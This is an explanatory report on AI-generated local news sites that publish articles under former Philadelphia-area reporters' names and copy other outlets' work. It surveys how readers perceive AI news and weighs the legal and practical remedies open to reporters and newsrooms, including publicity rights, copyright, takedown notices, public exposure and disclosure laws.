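People are generally poor at recognising AI writing unless they have practice. In an experiment OpenAI published in 2020, readers judged whether short news articles came from people or from its GPT-3 model. They were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 2025, Jenna Russell and other researchers tested people who often used chatbots for writing. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

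Mohit Iyyer, who worked on the newspaper study, says in the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* that readers "generally don't have a way to know" whether news comes from a person or AI. But the Columbia Journalism Review cites a recent Reuters Institute report that found readers can identify AI-generated news and like it less than human writing. Both could be right. Many more people now use chatbots and may recognise their style, but comparing two articles is easier than judging one alone on an unfamiliar site, as a Philadelphian who finds a story through a search engine usually must.

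Experiments with AI labels measure how people react once they believe that AI was involved. Simon and Toff found that people trust labelled news less. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, reports that people consider AI-generated headlines less accurate and less trustworthy than those attributed to human reporters.

Surveys also show that most people are uncomfortable with AI-made news. In one cited by *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by people, 21% with news made by AI with human oversight, and 12% with news made by AI alone. Pew found that 56% of Americans would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it, according to Russell and colleagues. Attitudes do not seem to have softened much since. Felix Simon's November 2026 article for Nieman Lab had a headline saying that audiences "still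 don't want it making their news".

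## What reporters and rival newsrooms can do

The former reporters' best legal claims concern the use of their names, so they would not have to prove that AI wrote the articles. Billy Penn's complaint that other sites copied its text is a copyright matter. Kennedy wrote about the Philadelphia sites on 13 November 2026 and about a lawsuit over AI-written local news four days later, but neither post mentions legal action by the reporters or Billy Penn.

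### Using a reporter's name without permission

New Jersey has no statute on the misuse of a person's name, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New Jersey*. But its courts have recognised the claim since at least 1907, when Thomas Edison sued a company for using his name, according to Practical Law's *Right of Publicity Laws* (2024). Plaintiffs must show that the defendant used their name or likeness without consent, benefited from it and caused damage. Courts have rarely examined the damage requirement, according to Digital Media Law Project's *New Jersey Right of Publicity Law*.

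The harder requirement is a "predominantly commercial purpose", which appears in Justia's *Faulkner v. Hasbro, Inc* (2016), a case about a toy hamster that shared a television presenter's name. Using a name to spread news or information does not count. The operator of centraljersey.com could argue that an article about the stock market is news. Andrew Martins could reasonably reply that the news doesn't depend on his name, which is there only to make the page look credible. But the best-known New Jersey cases concern advertisements and merchandise, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat a false byline.

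A Pennsylvania statute, 42 Pa.C.S. § 8316, lets people sue for damages and a court order if someone uses their name or likeness for a commercial or advertising purpose without written consent. The name must have "commercial value", which the statute defines as a valuable interest developed through "time, effort and money". The statute covers any living person (Justia, *Unauthorized use of name or likeness*, 2021), so a plaintiff apparently need not live in Pennsylvania. A court would still have to decide whether Pennsylvania law applied to a New Jersey site.

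The statute has an exception for naming the author of a lawfully produced written work. That would probably protect a site that republished Ken Downey Jr.'s old articles, but applying it to someone who did not write the article would be strange. The exception for news reports of public interest is a bigger obstacle, for the same reason as in New Jersey.

The closest precedent is *Eagle v. Morgan*, which a federal court in Philadelphia decided in 2013. Linda Eagle founded Edcomm, a banking education company, whose new owner fired her in June 2011. Edcomm staff then changed the password to her LinkedIn account and replaced most of her details with those of the interim chief executive, Sandi Morgan. Eagle's name stayed in the page's web address, according to *Ex-Employer's Hijacking of a LinkedIn Account Is a Publicity Rights Violation*, on Eric Goldman's blog. National Law Review reported that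 she proved her claim under the Pennsylvania statute and two related claims.

This helps the former reporters because a name alone can support a claim. The portrait shown with Martins's name is of a stranger, so it is not a use of his likeness. Edcomm had similarly put Morgan's photograph on Eagle's page. The judge was concerned that someone searching for Eagle would be "unwittingly directed" to information about Morgan and Edcomm, according to Courthouse News. An editor who looks up Martins and finds another man's face has much the same experience. If the man in the picture is real and did not consent, he might have a claim of his own.

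Eagle won no money because she could not identify any client or contract she had lost, according to National Law Review. She had been without the account for less than a month. Martins might have a better case for damages because he was looking for a job while the false page was online. But he would probably need evidence that an employer had rejected him because of the page, which few employers would volunteer. A court order to remove his name would not depend on such evidence in the same way.

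A reporter might also struggle to show that his name has commercial value. Eagle was well known in her field. In a 2022 Pennsylvania case, Strouse, a former company president, objected when the company's buyer kept using videos he had made. The court dismissed his claim partly because he had not alleged that his name had any special reputation, according to Internet Cases' *Court dismisses company executive's name and likeness lawsuit over YouTube videos*. Martins's four press awards would help him show that his name has one. The court also noted that Strouse had authorised the videos and that the buyer had acquired them with the business. A site's buyer could make the same argument about old articles, but not about ones published years after the reporter left.

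Pennsylvania also recognises an older claim for invasion of privacy that does not require a name to have commercial value, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Pennsylvania* explains. This claim may suit a little-known local reporter better than the statute, but the reporter would have only one year to sue.

### False endorsement and consumer protection

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, forbids using a name in a way likely to confuse people about whether the name's owner is connected with a product or approves of it. This is called false endorsement, and it does not require a registered trademark. In 1992 an appeals court upheld an order against producers who had called their film "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man" when King had not been involved in making it.

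But King was famous, and courts consider how well the product's audience knows the person. Parents in Hillsborough might recognise Steven Bassin's name from school sport, but most people searching for news about Lionel Messi would not. Eagle's federal trademark claim failed before trial, according to *Battle Over LinkedIn Account Between Employer and Employee Largely Gutted*, on Eric Goldman's blog. For most local reporters, the federal claim is probably weaker than the state ones.

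Consumer-protection law is even harder for a reporter to use in court. Pennsylvania limits private suits to people who bought or leased something and lost money as a result. New Jersey requires a measurable loss of money or property. The former reporters bought nothing from the sites, so a complaint to a state attorney general is more realistic. An attorney general can investigate even if no customer lost money, but does not have to take the case.

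The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, bans falsely posing as a government body or a business. The rule took effect in April 2024 and lets the agency seek civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today*. It does not cover impersonation of individuals. The FTC proposed adding that in 2024, citing AI-generated deepfakes among its reasons. The extension does not appear to have taken effect, because the last step listed in Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* is a hearing on 17 January 2025.

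The rule could still matter to the newspapers. Northeast Times is a business that publishes at patimes.media, so a different company that pretended to be Northeast Times at the old address might be breaking the rule, unless it had bought the right to use the newspaper's name. Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so the newspaper could complain to the agency but not sue under it.

### When nobody knows who runs the site

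A plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the domain registrar, web host or advertising company to hand over its customer's details. This costs money, and the details may be false or lead to a foreign company that ignores American judgments. Payne and the Question Everything podcast found the man behind the South Florida Standard without a court order, by having an expert examine the site's code.

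The reporters could also pressure companies that provide services to the site. Pennsylvania's statute protects publishers and distributors that have no "actual knowledge" of the unauthorised use, so a written notice with proof of identity would make it hard for a company to say later that it did not know.

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish, with an exception for intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook*, the Philadelphia newsreader Karen Hepp sued after her photograph appeared in online advertisements without her permission. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that her claim under the Pennsylvania statute fell within the exception, as Right of Publicity Roadmap reports. The ruling let that claim continue but did not establish that Facebook was liable. It is unclear how much the ruling would help in a claim against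 a web host, which is less involved with a page than a social network is. Section 230 does not protect a site's operator from liability for articles the site produces itself.

### What copyright protects

Copyright protects the way a writer expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. Suppose a local newspaper reports, "The board voted 5–2 to close the pool, ending a summer ritual older than most of its swimmers." Any other outlet can report the vote, even if the newspaper's reporter was the only one at the meeting, but it can't freely copy the rest of the sentence. Copyright also doesn't usually give the newspaper ownership of an interviewee's words.

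Near-verbatim copying is easier to challenge because changing a few words or the headline does not avoid infringement if most of the original expression remains. This helps Billy Penn, whose reporters found its language almost word for word on other sites. A site's operator could argue fair use, which allows some copying for purposes such as criticism, but that defense is weak for a competing site that republishes whole articles. Dated copies of both pages would be important evidence, since the operator can edit or delete its version at any time.

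A complete rewrite is much harder to challenge. When Hoodline's AI author "Ethan" recycled a scoop by Miami New Times, the basic facts were free to use. The difficult cases are partial rewrites, which change the words but follow the original's structure and choice of details. In 1999 an appeals court in New York found that a company had infringed a Japanese newspaper's copyright with English "abstracts" that closely followed its articles. In November 2025 a federal judge there let several publishers, including the owner of NJ.com, pursue a claim that the AI company Cohere's summaries were too close to their articles. That early ruling did not decide who was right.

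In 1963, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed the Pottstown newspaper to bring an unfair competition claim against a radio station for taking its local news. Federal copyright law has since overridden most state claims of this kind, so the case alone is unlikely to be enough against a site that rewrites Billy Penn's stories.

An American publisher must also register an article with the US Copyright Office before suing over it. The publisher can't claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, if it registers after copying begins and more than three months after publication. Statutory damages matter because the provable loss is often tiny. Assuming ads earn $5 per thousand views, a publisher that lost 1,000 views to a copy would have lost $5. Since 2024, news websites have been able to register a month of updates in one application for $95.

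### The Record North Shore's lawsuit

Kennedy (2026), in *A nonprofit news outlet in Chicago's suburbs sues an AI competitor*, reported on a case that may test these rules. The Record North Shore, a nonprofit in Wilmette, Illinois, covers eight communities with four full-time staff members and had $440,000 in revenue in 2025. It has sued Surround Sound Media in federal court, alleging that the company's North Shore Weekly "systematically and improperly republished" its reporting and photographs. It also named Robert Kellman, reportedly Surround Sound's founder, as a defendant.

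Surround Sound has about 175 local outlets, including the Lexington-Concord Courier, and 12 employees it calls "producers", according to Kennedy. That is almost 15 outlets for each producer. If each outlet published five articles a day, each producer would have about 73 articles to check daily.

The Record wants the court to forbid further copying, order the removal of its material and award up to $25,000 per incident. That amount is the maximum for each violation of a separate rule against removing or altering information that identifies a work's author or owner. Statutory damages for copyright infringement can reach $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. The Record may therefore be complaining about missing credits as well as copying.

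A Surround Sound official, Hilary Loewenstein, had "no comment" on the lawsuit. The company gave the Record a general statement saying that in its "hybrid newsrooms", AI tools monitor public records and prepare drafts, which journalists check and edit. If North Shore Weekly wrote its articles from public records, that would be a good answer to the claim of copying, because two outlets can use the same records, but it would not explain the Record's photographs. The statement doesn't address specific examples, and Kennedy had reported no formal defence or ruling as of 17 November.

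The photographs may be the strongest part of the case, because a site that publishes someone else's photograph has copied the work itself, while a language model can restate an article's facts in new words. Kennedy thought the Record might not be able to do much about articles that Surround Sound had merely rewritten, which he said newspapers had done to each other's work for decades or even centuries. A victory based on the photographs would therefore do little for Billy Penn if its own complaint concerned only rewritten text.

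### Takedown notices and complaints to advertisers

A newsroom can act on copied text without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it can send the copying site's web host a notice identifying the original article and the copy. A host that promptly removes the copy keeps its protection from copyright claims. Google accepts similar notices for pages in its search results.

The operator can object by sending a counter-notice, and the host can then restore the article unless the newsroom sues. But a counter-notice must give the operator's name and address and accept the authority of an American court, so an anonymous operator may prefer to lose the article. The main weakness of takedown notices is that a newsroom has to identify each copied article, and software can produce new ones faster than a small staff can find them. Some hosts abroad also ignore American notices.

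These notices cover only copyright, so Bassin could not use one to remove his name from an article he did not write. He would have to rely on the host's rules against impersonation. The reporters probably don't own the copyright in their old articles, since an employer normally owns what its staff write. If the operator of centraljersey.com acquired the domain without the articles, the newspapers' owner could demand that the operator remove them, but that would erase still more of Martins's work.

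Advertising companies can cut off a site's ad income, but Google did so only partly for the Ashland Daily Tidings. A site that earns its money from paid links would lose little.

### Does public exposure work?

An earlier case of false news in Philadelphia involved 31 flattering articles on Sheriff Rochelle Bilal's campaign website, which attributed them to real outlets, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and WHYY. The Inquirer (2024) questioned the articles in February 2024. WHYY's *Philly sheriff’s campaign takes down bogus ‘news’ stories posted to site* reported that the campaign removed them and said a consultant had generated them with an AI chatbot.

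Sports Illustrated also dropped a company after being exposed in 2023. The company had supplied articles under invented authors' names, but the magazine denied that AI had written the articles, according to AP's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* (2023). The table compares these cases with others that journalists exposed.

| Site or company | What changed after exposure | Did it keep publishing? |
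|---|---|---|
| Bilal's campaign site | Removed the false articles | Not a news site |
| Sports Illustrated | Dropped the supplier | Yes |
| South Florida Standard | Removed biographies, then went offline | No |
| Brown Brothers Media | Deleted many articles | Paused "for now" |
| TUAW | Replaced many real names | Yes, at least at first |
| Ashland Daily Tidings | Replaced several real names | Yes |
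| Hoodline | Removed portraits and biographies | Yes |

Exposure led only two of these operations to close or pause, but it often got a real person's name removed. It is therefore more likely to help Bassin, Downey and Martins than Billy Penn, because a site can keep using Billy Penn's text under any byline. The table probably overstates how well exposure works, because it includes only cases that drew enough attention for journalists to report the result. An operator can also start again cheaply, as the South Florida Standard's founder did.

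Reporters can limit the damage without waiting for the operator to act. They can use a personal website or their current employer's staff page to list their real work, show the right photograph and state when they left the old paper. Saved copies of award-winning articles would help Martins with job applications even if centraljersey.com never restored the originals.

Kennedy recommended that rival newsrooms do what software cannot, such as meeting readers at farmers' markets and organising events. He also suggested that online-only outlets consider a print edition to stand out, though he accepted that few could afford one.

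### Protecting a title when it is sold

A publisher can prevent much of this harm before a sale. It could keep the old domain and redirect it to the new one, or license the name on terms that let the publisher take it back. If it sells the domain, it could use the contract to forbid new articles under former employees' names, require the buyer to close or freeze their author pages, and impose the same terms on any later buyer. Reporters could ask for the right to enforce these terms themselves, since a publisher that has closed may have no money or reason to sue.

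The archive needs separate protection. Philadelphia Weekly's archives survived its sale, as Axios found, but another buyer could delete them. Depositing a full copy with a library would preserve the record whatever the buyer did. None of these terms would help if the publisher let its domain registration lapse.

A newspaper that still owns its name may be able to recover a lapsed domain. Under the international procedure for .com disputes, it must show that the address matches its trademark, that the new holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A case at the World Intellectual Property Organization starts at $1,500, usually takes a couple of months, and can go ahead even if the holder is anonymous or doesn't reply. This procedure could be the most effective remedy for Northeast Times and South Philly Review, but probably not if their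 owner sold the domains voluntarily. Former reporters can't use the procedure to recover a newspaper's address.

Union contracts can help current staff. In 2026 employees of the Philadelphia Inquirer approved a three-year contract that limits the newspaper's use of AI, according to Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. Such a contract would not automatically bind a company that later bought only the newspaper's web address.

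### Laws requiring news sites to disclose AI

No federal law seems to require news sites to label AI-written articles. The Pennsylvania House passed a broad bill on labelling AI-generated content in April 2024, but it did not become law that session. In early 2026, supporters of New York's proposed FAIR News Act announced the bill, which would require labels on news substantially created with generative AI, and human review before publication.

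From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act is due to require disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If Surround Sound has described its newsrooms accurately, their articles would be exempt, so a similar American law might not require the company to label anything.

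The free-speech objection is that a labelling law forces publishers to print something they have not chosen to say. American courts allow the government to require some factual disclosures in advertising but give news more protection. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers' websites publish details about the political advertisements they carried. Supporters of AI labels can answer that a short factual notice leaves the article unchanged and helps readers judge it. That is a serious argument, but the court blocked the Maryland law even though it also required only factual information.

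Enforcement would also be difficult. A state would have to prove that AI wrote an article, and an anonymous operator abroad could ignore the law while established newspapers paid lawyers to comply. A ban on knowingly publishing new articles under a real person's name without consent would be narrower. The person named could help prove the deception, and the ban would apply whether a machine or a freelancer wrote the article.
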